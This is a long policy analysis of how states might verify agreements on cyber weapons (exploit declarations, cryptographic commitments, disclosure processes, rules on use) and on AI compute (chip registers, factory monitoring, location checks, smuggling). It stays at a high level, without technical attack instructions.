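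Suppose a state's intelligence agency finds a flaw in a common office router on 3 March and notifies the rival state that it holds one more vulnerability. By 25 March, after the 22 days that BUSBY's researchers typically needed, the agency has a working exploit and sends a second notice. In May it gives a copy to the army, so one identifier now covers copies at two locations. In June operators use the exploit to enter ten foreign networks and leave an implant in each. The state now holds one vulnerability, one exploit, ten implants and ten accesses. A treaty could count these as one item or as 22, depending on its definitions, so a limit of 100 items could be strict or generous.

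In September the router's maker discovers the flaw and issues a patch. The state must now report that its exploit is spent, although it still works against users who have not installed the patch. If the state sends the notice the next day, its rival can guess which patch was responsible and search old network records for break-ins through that router, which would expose past operations. The state could send its notices in a batch every six months, but its rival would then have no up-to-date count between reports.

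It would also be hard to prove that a cyber weapon had been destroyed. Russia could fill a missile silo with rubble and let satellites photograph it. An agency could delete an exploit in front of inspectors, but it could not show that no other copy existed.

### What inspectors would learn

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, doubted that a count of cyber tools would be useful. A state can regenerate code indefinitely, and a tool that works against one network may be useless against another, so two states with equal numbers of tools may not be equally strong. Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, also thought verification would require too much access. Programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need to see all of a government's networks. They would learn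 where those networks were weak, which could help their own government attack.

National technical means would not solve this problem. Satellites observe from a distance, but the cyber equivalent is to break into the other state's networks. If the other state discovers the intruder, it can't easily tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, spying for other reasons or preparing an attack. Borghard and Lonergan feared that it might retaliate, and monitoring would then undermine the stability the treaty was meant to protect.

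In *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (2021), the legal scholar Przemysław Roguski reached a similar view of network access. He also explained that inspecting a cyber weapon means reading its code, and a government that has read the code can repair its own systems and update its malware detection. An exploit may therefore stop working once it has been inspected, unlike a missile. The inspectors' government could also keep the flaw secret and use it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that opened its exploits to inspection would lose much of what the treaty allowed it to keep.

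Both objections are strong, but neither applies to every item. Once a software maker has patched a flaw, the flaw is public, so a state could show inspectors an exploit for it. These exploits, however, are the least valuable part of the state's arsenal.

If a state reports a software flaw to the maker and the maker patches it, every copy of the exploit stops working against up-to-date systems, including copies the state has hidden. Borghard and Lonergan therefore went too far when they also wrote that virtual weapons "by definition cannot be destroyed". Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, treats disclosing flaws for patching as the most realistic form of cyber disarmament. Anyone can check that the patch exists, but this doesn't show how many flaws remain, and a state can choose to disclose the flaws it values least.

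### Proving that an entry exists

Cryptographers have proposed a counterpart, for data, to the covers that hid the design of New START's reentry vehicles during a count.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. A state runs a database entry and a long random number through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. It gives the fingerprint to its rival, who can't work back to the entry. When the state later reveals the entry and the random number, the rival runs the same formula and compares the fingerprints. If they match, the state has not altered the entry since handing over the fingerprint.

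*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) applies this idea to a declaration of nuclear sites, with North Korea as the example. The state hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until it has a single fingerprint for the entire declaration. With 1,024 entries, it can later open one by revealing that entry and ten fingerprints, while the other entries stay sealed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) makes a related proposal for whole stockpiles of warheads, which inspectors had no adequate way to monitor under past treaties.

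A state could commit to its list of exploits in the same way. Once a patch had removed most of an exploit's value, the state could open that entry and show that it had declared the exploit months earlier. This would answer much of Roguski's objection, because the rival would see the code only then.

Omissions are the harder problem. The nuclear proposal deals with them by dividing the country into a grid and making an entry for every square, including those with no nuclear site. Inspectors can pick a square, ask the state to open its entry and travel there to check it. A state could try to make a similar grid of software programs and their functions, but if it recorded that it had no means of attacking a certain program, inspectors would have nowhere to go to check.

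When defenders catch an exploit, they could test the suspected state's declaration by asking it to show that it had declared that exploit. If a state had declared only 70% of its stock and chose which exploits to use at random, there would be an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of five caught exploits was undeclared. However, a careful cheater would use its declared exploits first and save the hidden ones for a war. A state that opened an entry to prove it had declared an exploit would also be admitting to the attack.

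A state could also cheat by filling its list with worthless entries and then offering to delete them as a concession. A zero-knowledge proof could prevent this, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) produced such proofs for known flaws in earlier versions of widely used software, including Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that leaked information, and a memory flaw in FFmpeg, which handles graphics.

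Cuéllar and colleagues wanted to help analysts show that a flaw exists without revealing it. Under a treaty, the rival would still learn which program contained the flaw and could search that program for it. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), which considers similar proofs for bug-hunting competitions, also warns that practical software presents many engineering problems.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a state holds at least a certain number of exploits. Verifying a treaty limit requires evidence that the state holds no more than the limit allows. None of these tools provides that evidence, because the state decides which exploits to enter.

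### Finding the flaws that two states share

In *ExTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) at the Technical University of Darmstadt chose a narrower aim. They designed a system that would show states which software flaws they both held without revealing the others. They assumed that a state would be more willing to give up a flaw that a rival also knew, since the flaw would be less useful for attack and more dangerous to the state's own systems.

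Each entry contains the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the vulnerable function. In Reinhold and colleagues' prototype, each state hashes its entries and stores the resulting fingerprints on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Any participant can search for matching fingerprints at any time.

But the system can't add a random number to each entry, because two states that find the same flaw must independently produce the same fingerprint. An attacker could therefore hash likely combinations of products and function names on its own computers until one matched a rival's entry, without the rival noticing. Reinhold and colleagues estimated that there were about 2⁸¹ possible identifiers and considered this too few, since function names usually consist of ordinary words.

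They then designed a version without a shared ledger. It uses multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data. They did not build the full system, but they timed a random calculation of the same size. With five states and up to 500 flaws each, it took 31 minutes on five servers. They estimated just over eight hours for 15 states with 1,000 flaws each, which seems fast enough for a check states might run weekly.

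This design would not enforce a limit either. Each state fills its unused places with random values to hide how many flaws it holds, and nothing forces it to enter every flaw. The other states must take part in every search, so a government could end the monitoring by withdrawing, much as Iran did when it removed cameras. A state could also enter guesses about flaws it did not hold, hoping to persuade a rival to give one up.

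There might be few matches if rediscovery is as rare as BUSBY's records suggest. Reinhold and colleagues also left for future work whether experts in different countries would describe the same flaw in the same way. If they did not, the system would miss some matches.

| Proposal | What it could show | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* | An entry was in the original declaration | A design for nuclear sites |
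| Cuéllar and colleagues | Somebody knows a real flaw in a given program | Working proofs for known flaws |
| Reinhold and colleagues, blockchain | Two states hold the same flaw | A prototype that attackers could search by guessing |
| Reinhold and colleagues, multi-party computation | Two states hold the same flaw | A design, with timings from a random calculation |

### Monitoring the capacity to make exploits

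If a monitor can't count exploits, it might measure a state's capacity to produce them. But exploit production has no obvious equivalent of the gate at Votkinsk. Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that finding vulnerabilities depends mainly on skill instead of physical infrastructure, which makes it hard to restrict or to tie to a place. Five inputs are worth testing separately:

| Input | Can a rival see it? | Is it specific to offence? | Can a state move or hide it? | Is it safe to reveal? |
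|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Partly | Rarely | Yes, by using contractors | Numbers are safer than names |
| Budget | Sometimes, as a total | Rarely in published figures | Yes, in secret or civilian budgets | Totals are fairly safe |
| Purchases from brokers | Hardly ever | Often | Yes, through intermediaries | Not the details |
| Testing facilities | Buildings, but not what they test | Rarely | Mostly | Contents could reveal targets |
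| Computing | Large data centres | No | Yes, within other work | Totals are safer than records of use |

*Staff.* An offensive cyber force needs developers, operators, linguists, planners and lawyers as well as people who find software flaws. Borghard and Lonergan thought skill might be easier to measure than weapons, but it depends on the quality of staff as well as their number. Researchers work for universities, security companies and bug bounty programmes, through which software makers pay for reports of flaws, as well as for governments. According to Benincasa, one researcher may report some flaws to the makers, sell others and keep the rest. Counting staff could distinguish a programme of 50 people from one of 5,000, but it would not show how many exploits either had produced. A list of names would also help foreign intelligence services choose whom to recruit or hack.

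A rival can infer little about a state's output from its cyber budget because prices vary so much. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from 2026, gives the price of a zero-day exploit for a web browser as a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. A state that spent $60 million could buy 200 exploits at $300,000 each or 20 at $3 million each. Governments can also classify this spending or combine it with spending on ordinary computer security.

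Monitoring purchases from exploit brokers would be more like monitoring a factory gate, since some flaws pass through brokers on their way to governments. A treaty could require brokers to report each sale, and these records would be more specific to offence than a payroll. But researchers can sell directly to governments, brokers can move abroad, and reporting a sale could reduce an exploit's value, which depends largely on few people knowing about it. The records would also miss exploits developed by a state's own researchers.

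*Testing facilities.* Cyber forces rehearse on ranges, which are copies of networks, to avoid harming real ones. Defenders train on ranges too, and much of a range can be software on ordinary servers. Some rehearsals may need physical equipment, such as the controllers that run a particular kind of power station. An unusual purchase of that equipment might alert a rival, but declaring it would reveal what the state was preparing to attack.

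None of these inputs alone supports a limit. Staff numbers and budgets could still be useful as a confidence-building measure, because a large change would give the other side a reason to ask questions.

### Whether AI makes production visible

Computing used to be a minor input to producing a cyber arsenal, but AI tools are changing that. According to Wired-Gov, specialists have typically taken months or years to find and weaponise a zero-day, and systems built on large language models now automate several parts of the work. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that in August 2026 the security company Mandiant described an AI system that had found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during one investigation. Mandiant reported these results itself, and a flaw in one organisation's software is not necessarily useful against anyone else.

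OpenAI has reported a case closer to the production of cyber weapons. Its model GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days on its own during an evaluation, according to the September issue of *Policy Pulse*. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first to reach that level on its scale. A treaty that required notice of every new zero-day would therefore have to cover discoveries that a private company makes while testing a product.

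If machines take over from human researchers, producing cyber weapons will depend more on advanced chips, which are expensive and sit in visible data centres. A monitor could then estimate a state's capacity from its computing power instead of trying to judge the skill of its hackers.

Bug-hunting could be hard to detect from computing use because it may need only a small part of a state's capacity. Hypothetically, an agency using 1,000 chips for a week would need only 1% of what a data centre with 100,000 chips can supply in that time. The agency could hide the work among thousands of ordinary jobs or spread it over several sites. A limit on total computing tight enough to prevent bug-hunting would also stop most civilian uses of AI.

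Even a perfect record of the computing would not show whether it was done for attack or defence. Mandiant used its system for defence, but an attacker could run the same search on the same code and get the same list of flaws. The difference is whether the people who receive the list report the flaws or keep them. Computing therefore does not meet the test of being specific to offence.

Controlling AI models might work better than counting chips, as long as only a few companies have the strongest ones. Developers can restrict access and keep records of what customers ask for. In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to pull Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model able to find and exploit software flaws, three days after its release to selected defenders, according to the June issue of *Policy Pulse*. The government later gave the model initial clearance to help protect American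 infrastructure.

The US government could act because the developer was American and the model was on the developer's own servers. It would have much less control over a model whose weights anyone could download, and a foreign government would be unlikely to let American officials read its agencies' requests to a model. AI may make cyber production more visible to the companies that supply the models and to their own governments without giving rivals the same view.

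If AI tools also speed up rediscovery, the matching system of Reinhold and colleagues would be more useful than it looked in 2023, but states would need to update their declarations more often.

### What disclosure figures leave out

Governments already decide which flaws to report and which to keep, so a monitor might track those decisions as they are made. The United States has the best-documented procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that an agency that finds a zero-day submits a description with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. A secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how the decision would affect them. If they disagree, their representatives vote. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days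 to do so. Otherwise, a board reviews the flaw again the following year.

The published results fit on one page. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the government had kept secret in earlier years. The office could not say how many the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

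The total does not show how many flaws the government kept. American officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews through this process. Agencies would have kept about three flaws if the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new submissions, but 29 if they were half.

The ten older flaws show that the board had retained a stock, but not how large it was. The board would have held about 100 flaws if it released one in ten of them each year, and about 500 if it released one in 50. The release rate is secret and probably varies, since the board may release a flaw early if it learns that criminals or foreign governments are using it.

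Some flaws never reach the board for a vote. Zero Day reports exemptions for flaws that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement and for those they receive from foreign governments under certain agreements. The government's full holding depends on several flows:

flaws kept at year's end = flaws kept at the start + found + bought + received from allies − disclosed − lost in other ways

The public figure covers only disclosures, so a rise from 39 to 80 could mean that agencies were giving up more of their stock, or that they were finding many more flaws and keeping more as well.

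Congress receives more information, because its intelligence committees are entitled to a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they excluded and how many they disclosed. Senator Ron Wyden's office told Zero Day that even these reports are not transparent enough for proper oversight. The United States could share the numbers with a treaty partner without naming any flaw, but the partner would have no way to check them.

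Other governments publish less. Britain has an equities process but releases little about its results, and the Netherlands has a policy of disclosing flaws unless it has a specific reason to keep them. According to Benincasa, most EU countries have no public rule for the flaws their agencies hold.

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report security flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The same regulations generally forbid people to publish a flaw before a patch is available, or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry passes the reports to the national computer emergency team and to a centre linked to the police.

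The official purpose is to get flaws repaired quickly. The rule also gives the government early knowledge of flaws that its own hackers could use before a patch arrives. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that an increase in zero-day attacks by groups based in China probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but defenders may have caught more attacks, so the increase doesn't prove that officials passed reports to hackers.

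The Chinese rule shows that a government can make companies report flaws within days. But the reports go to the government whose arsenal a rival would want to check. If Beijing published the number of reports, the figure would include ordinary bugs that companies fixed at once and exclude flaws that state researchers found.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. They must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Before the law took effect, senior figures from more than 50 organisations, including Google, warned that it could give many public authorities access to a live list of unrepaired flaws. The reports should make it clearer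 which flaws attackers use, but they will not reveal a stockpile that nobody has used.

### Regulating use instead of possession

Attacks leave evidence on the victim's own network, so investigators don't need access to the attacker's. This is one reason some writers would regulate how states use cyber tools rather than the tools themselves. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study of older arms agreements, favours rules about behaviour and outcomes because technical definitions soon go out of date. It also prefers separate agreements on specific threats to a single general treaty.

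A rule on use would cover more attacks than a limit on exploits. If states agreed not to disable hospitals, the ban would apply whether attackers used a zero-day, a stolen password or a corrupted software update. A limit on exploits would cover only the zero-day. A rule on use would also let agencies keep software flaws for espionage, which they are very unlikely to give up.

In 2015 a UN group of experts agreed on 11 voluntary cyber norms, including a general commitment to handle vulnerabilities responsibly. Talks in a later group failed in 2017, after China and Russia rejected references to self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. A wider UN group reached consensus on a report in 2021, and a permanent forum was due to start work in 2026. Benincasa notes that these efforts have not produced rules on when a state must disclose a flaw.

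Verification would then depend on identifying the attacker. Borghard and Lonergan point out that a victim must be confident enough of the attacker's identity to respond, and must also convince the treaty's other members. The victim may not discover an attack until long after it began, which makes any punishment a weaker deterrent. The Stimson Center describes proposals for a group of independent experts who would investigate attacks by a common method, but governments have shown little interest.

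*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold 2023) addresses the opposite problem, in which a state wants to show that it was not involved in an attack, and offers a proof of concept as a way to calm a crisis. The method could help a government that an attacker had tried to frame. It would be weaker evidence if the state might have attacked through contractors or rented servers abroad, since records from its own networks would not show the attack.

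Governments would also have to decide what counts as use. In the SolarWinds operation, intruders added malicious code to updates for a widely used network management program. Some governments hold that entering a foreign network without causing significant harm does not violate international law. Roguski wants them to reconsider, because that view could leave operations such as SolarWinds unregulated. An implant in a power company's network may be meant to collect information or to cut off the electricity later, and its presence alone may not show which.

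A ban on using cyber weapons gives little warning, because the victim detects a violation when the damage has begun and breakout is already over. Such a ban can deter attacks and give governments grounds for a joint response, but a state that relied on it would have to keep its defences ready.

Controls on transfers are a middle option between limits on possession and limits on use. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess the risk that exported weapons will contribute to war crimes or other serious abuses, and to report their exports and imports each year. A similar rule could require governments to assess and report exploit sales. However, the treaty has no explicit enforcement mechanism, and a digital sale is easier to conceal than a shipment of rifles.

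The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, already covers "intrusion software", which it defines partly by the ability to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. Roguski doubts that this definition could support an arms limit, because governments that restrict sales to others still want such software for their own police and intelligence agencies. The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched to address the trade in hacking tools, has produced a non-binding code of practice for states.

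Roguski also recommends improving the security of the commercial software that most cyber weapons exploit. A state can do this without an agreement and without knowing which cyber weapons its rivals have.

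## Could an AI agreement verify the capacity to build advanced systems?

A state could hide a copy of a finished AI model's weights as easily as it hides an exploit. The thousands of chips needed to train a leading model are harder to hide because they require large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Governments that wanted to limit advanced AI could therefore try to verify how much computing a state could do with its chips.

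Verification would also have to cover chip factories, which determine how fast a state can add chips. A state with few chips but large factories could do little now and much more in two years. Without factories, even a state with enough chips to train models now would lose capacity as those chips wore out.

### Where the chips come from

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants run the process used for most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Packaging plants join processor and memory, other companies build the result into servers, and data centre operators install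 the servers and connect them to power.

This account comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such a narrow supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. They acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. This is a serious exception for an agreement between the United States and China, because the Chinese plants are the ones American officials would most need to watch and can least easily enter.

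Taiwan, which Beijing claims, is another complication. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement. It already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A register of chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt development of artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until developers can build it safely. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less computation than developers used for several leading models of 2025.

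Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and give an international body a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. The state would then update the register at least every 90 days, about twice as often as the New START parties exchanged theirs.

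Suppose a company in Shanghai orders 1,000 chips. Inspectors record them at the factory and follow them through testing, packaging and assembly. The governments involved notify the international body at least 14 days before the shipment, which the body has to approve, and inspectors may watch the delivery. The chips go into a declared data centre and appear in the next register. If ten of them later fail, they still count as working chips until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, so the owner can't write them off and repair them somewhere else. New START required governments to report movements of weapons but not to get approval for them.

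States would have to stop making AI chips at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. The United States and China, as the founding members of the treaty's council, could also cap how many chips factories made each year, to prevent a state from building up capacity and then leaving the treaty. The draft is stricter about sales of chipmaking machines than about sales of chips because chips usually last only a few years, while the machines could supply new ones for much longer.

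Scher and colleagues concede that letting governments keep AI chips would shorten breakout time. If states dismantled all their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft lets chips and factories keep operating because existing AI services are useful, and it relies on monitoring to expose a violation early enough.

Under the draft agreement, a state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. A government that had decided to race for advanced AI would seem to have little reason to comply. Russia stopped sending New START notifications on the same day it gave formal notice of its suspension. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but they did not include these in the draft.

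The register would also show each government where its rival's chips were. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. But the state that hands over the register faces the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, because its rival could use the register as a list of targets. The locations of the largest commercial data centres are mostly public already, so the risk is greater for military and intelligence sites. The draft allows less intrusive checks at those sites, which might make them the most likely place to cheat.

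### How quickly a register would go out of date

In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers was growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, it rises about 58% between six-monthly declarations. If states updated a register every 90 days, performance would rise about 25% between updates. To keep the increase between reports below 10%, states would have to report every 38 days, the same interval as for exploits that last a year on average.

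The pace may have changed since early 2025. If performance grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would rise by 22% in six months, and if it grew fourfold a year, it would double in that time. Growth is also uneven, because a country's capacity jumps when an operator switches on a large data centre. But data centres take long enough to build that a rival could see much of the growth coming, as naval powers could with each other's warships between the world wars. The 14-day notices would also keep the register current between updates, so growth in declared capacity looks manageable.

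Undeclared capacity is more dangerous because a cluster may need very little time to finish a banned training run. Scher and colleagues calculated the times in this table, assuming the chips run at half their top speed. Each power figure is the number of chips multiplied by the 700 watts that one H100 draws.

| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Usefulness of satellite images |
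|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | High |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Some |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | None |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | None |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete seven banned runs in the 90 days between updates. Under the timing rule, inspectors would have to inspect more often than every 12 days to catch one in progress, even if analysis and response took no time. At a site with 100,000 chips, no schedule of visits would be frequent enough. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring inside declared facilities and keeps clusters elsewhere so small that a banned run would take two years.

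These times overstate the danger if breakout means building a system that gives a state a decisive advantage. Developers had already trained dozens of models above the limit by 2025, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low, partly because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. If a dangerous system needed 100 times the compute limit, training it would take 12 days with 100,000 chips and more than three years with 1,000.

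### Finding undeclared data centres

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually has a large building, its own electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature, all visible to satellites. Power lines also reveal the largest sites. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible to satellites. It could also put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

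These methods stop being useful for clusters of about 1,000 chips, which draw less than a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors would then have to rely on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about smuggling. Scher and colleagues think governments could register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, although the treaty text gives states only 120 days to find every cluster. No government has tested these estimates, and two years is probably more realistic than 120 days.

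Small sites matter more as developers get better at distributed training, in which several data centres share one training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. They expected that a state breaking an agreement would train this way, even if law-abiding developers still preferred a few big data centres. They therefore recommended tracking chips instead of mainly searching for buildings.

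*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes the worst case, in which distributed training loses almost no efficiency. Monitoring would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Harack and colleagues thought states could learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing and power without the rival's help, but could not reliably learn what the rival was computing.

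### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, record their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start doing this immediately, provided the monitored state let the inspectors in.

The alternative is to verify a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so a server in Singapore can't get a reply from a chip in Shenzhen in less than 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server.

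In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objected that smugglers could route such messages through other computers. That would work against a system that relied on internet addresses, but not against a timed check, because a detour slows the reply and makes the chip seem farther away. Scher and Thiergart saw the key as the real weakness. Anyone who extracted it could give it to a computer in Singapore, which would then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler might find extracting the key too difficult, but a government with a chip laboratory might not. Scher and Thiergart expected that chips would need better protection against tampering before rival states could trust them.

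Some location checking already exists. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets Nvidia verify chips' identity and location when American officials carry out inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties. Converge Digest reports that the software uses cryptography to check that a chip's built-in code is genuine.

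### The American law on chip location

As of 4 December 2026, no US law required location checks, but Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

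The Chip Security Act may not lead to chips that report their own location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill as drafted would also accept facility inspections or statements from companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, quotes the March version, which lists "periodic on-site audits" among the options. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that a company could move incriminating items before the auditors arrived. Advance warning helps a cheater, but auditors who checked serial numbers would at least force the owner to bring the same chips back.

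In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do the tracking. They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers suggests that tracking is feasible when the owner cooperates, but it is little evidence that tracking would work on an uncooperative owner with the resources of a state.

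Even a strict version of the act would cover only half of what an agreement needs, because it would tell Washington where American chips are abroad but tell Beijing nothing about chips in the United States. The Chinese government would also have little reason to trust software that reports to Nvidia and American officials.

| Method | What it can show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International chip register | Where declared chips are | A proposal, though manufacturers and distributors hold sales records |
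| Factory monitoring | How many new chips enter the supply chain | A proposal, with the methods left to an unwritten annex |
| On-site counts | Whether declared chips are present | Possible now wherever states allow access |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | In use by Nvidia, but not secure enough for rival states |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and their power lines | Available now |
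| Power data | Sites with unusually high consumption | Available to governments at home, and they would have to share it |

### Comparing chips with missiles and uranium

At the factory, AI chips meet most of the conditions that made missiles observable at Votkinsk. Inspectors would have few plants to watch, and a state can't easily build a secret one without machines that only one company makes. In this respect, chips may be easier to monitor than Iran's centrifuges, whose later rotors used a material that many industries buy.

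Monitoring the factory gate is a weaker check for AI chips, because a person can carry one. Some of the same plants also make smartphone chips, so inspectors can't judge a shipment by its size and would have to examine the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. Future designs might be harder to tell apart, and even now, according to the draft, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced ones.

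Chips are easier to account for than uranium because a factory can number every chip, whereas an enrichment plant always has some material it can't measure. But the accounts would need to be much more accurate than those Cochran examined at plutonium plants. If factories made a million chips a year and lost track of 0.1% of them, the missing 1,000 could complete a banned training run in 12 days.

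Chips compare worst on the starting stock, because companies have sold AI chips for years without an international record and smugglers have moved some of them. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 alone, or roughly a tenth of China's training capacity. Both figures are uncertain because nobody has a record of the smuggling that succeeded.

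Court cases suggest the trade is large. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars to China. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a senator's office cited reports of at least eight networks that each made deals worth more than $100 million. At the 2025 price of an H100, that sum would buy about 3,200 chips. If one buyer put them in one place, they could reach the draft's limit in less than four days. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines from such cases.

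Scher and colleagues dispute the argument that old chips will soon stop mattering because new production will dwarf them. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, which stays the same even as their share of the world's computing power shrinks. For example, if a state hides a tenth of that computing power, and the total grows 2.5 times a year while the hidden part doesn't grow, the hidden share falls to about 0.6% after three years.

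Which side is right depends on the agreement's purpose. If two governments mainly fear falling behind each other, a hidden share of 0.6% hardly matters, and monitoring new production might be enough. If they fear that any state might build a single uncontrollable system, the old chips remain a threat until they wear out. With an average life of four years and a constant risk of failure, half would still work after almost three years. A state that couldn't buy replacements would probably look after them.

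### What capacity leaves out

A chip's location doesn't show who uses it. In Hoefer's example, a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where they do this. A register of the chips on each state's territory would therefore understate what companies renting chips abroad could do, and overstate the capacity of countries like Malaysia that host data centres for others.

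The same chips can also do both permitted and banned work. A data centre with 100,000 chips might answer customers' questions all year, or it might stop for three hours to train a model and exceed the draft's training limit. Its building, power lines and serial numbers would be the same either way. Its power use might not show which work it had done either. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to tell from such outside measurements what the chips were doing, especially if a government wanted to mislead the observer.

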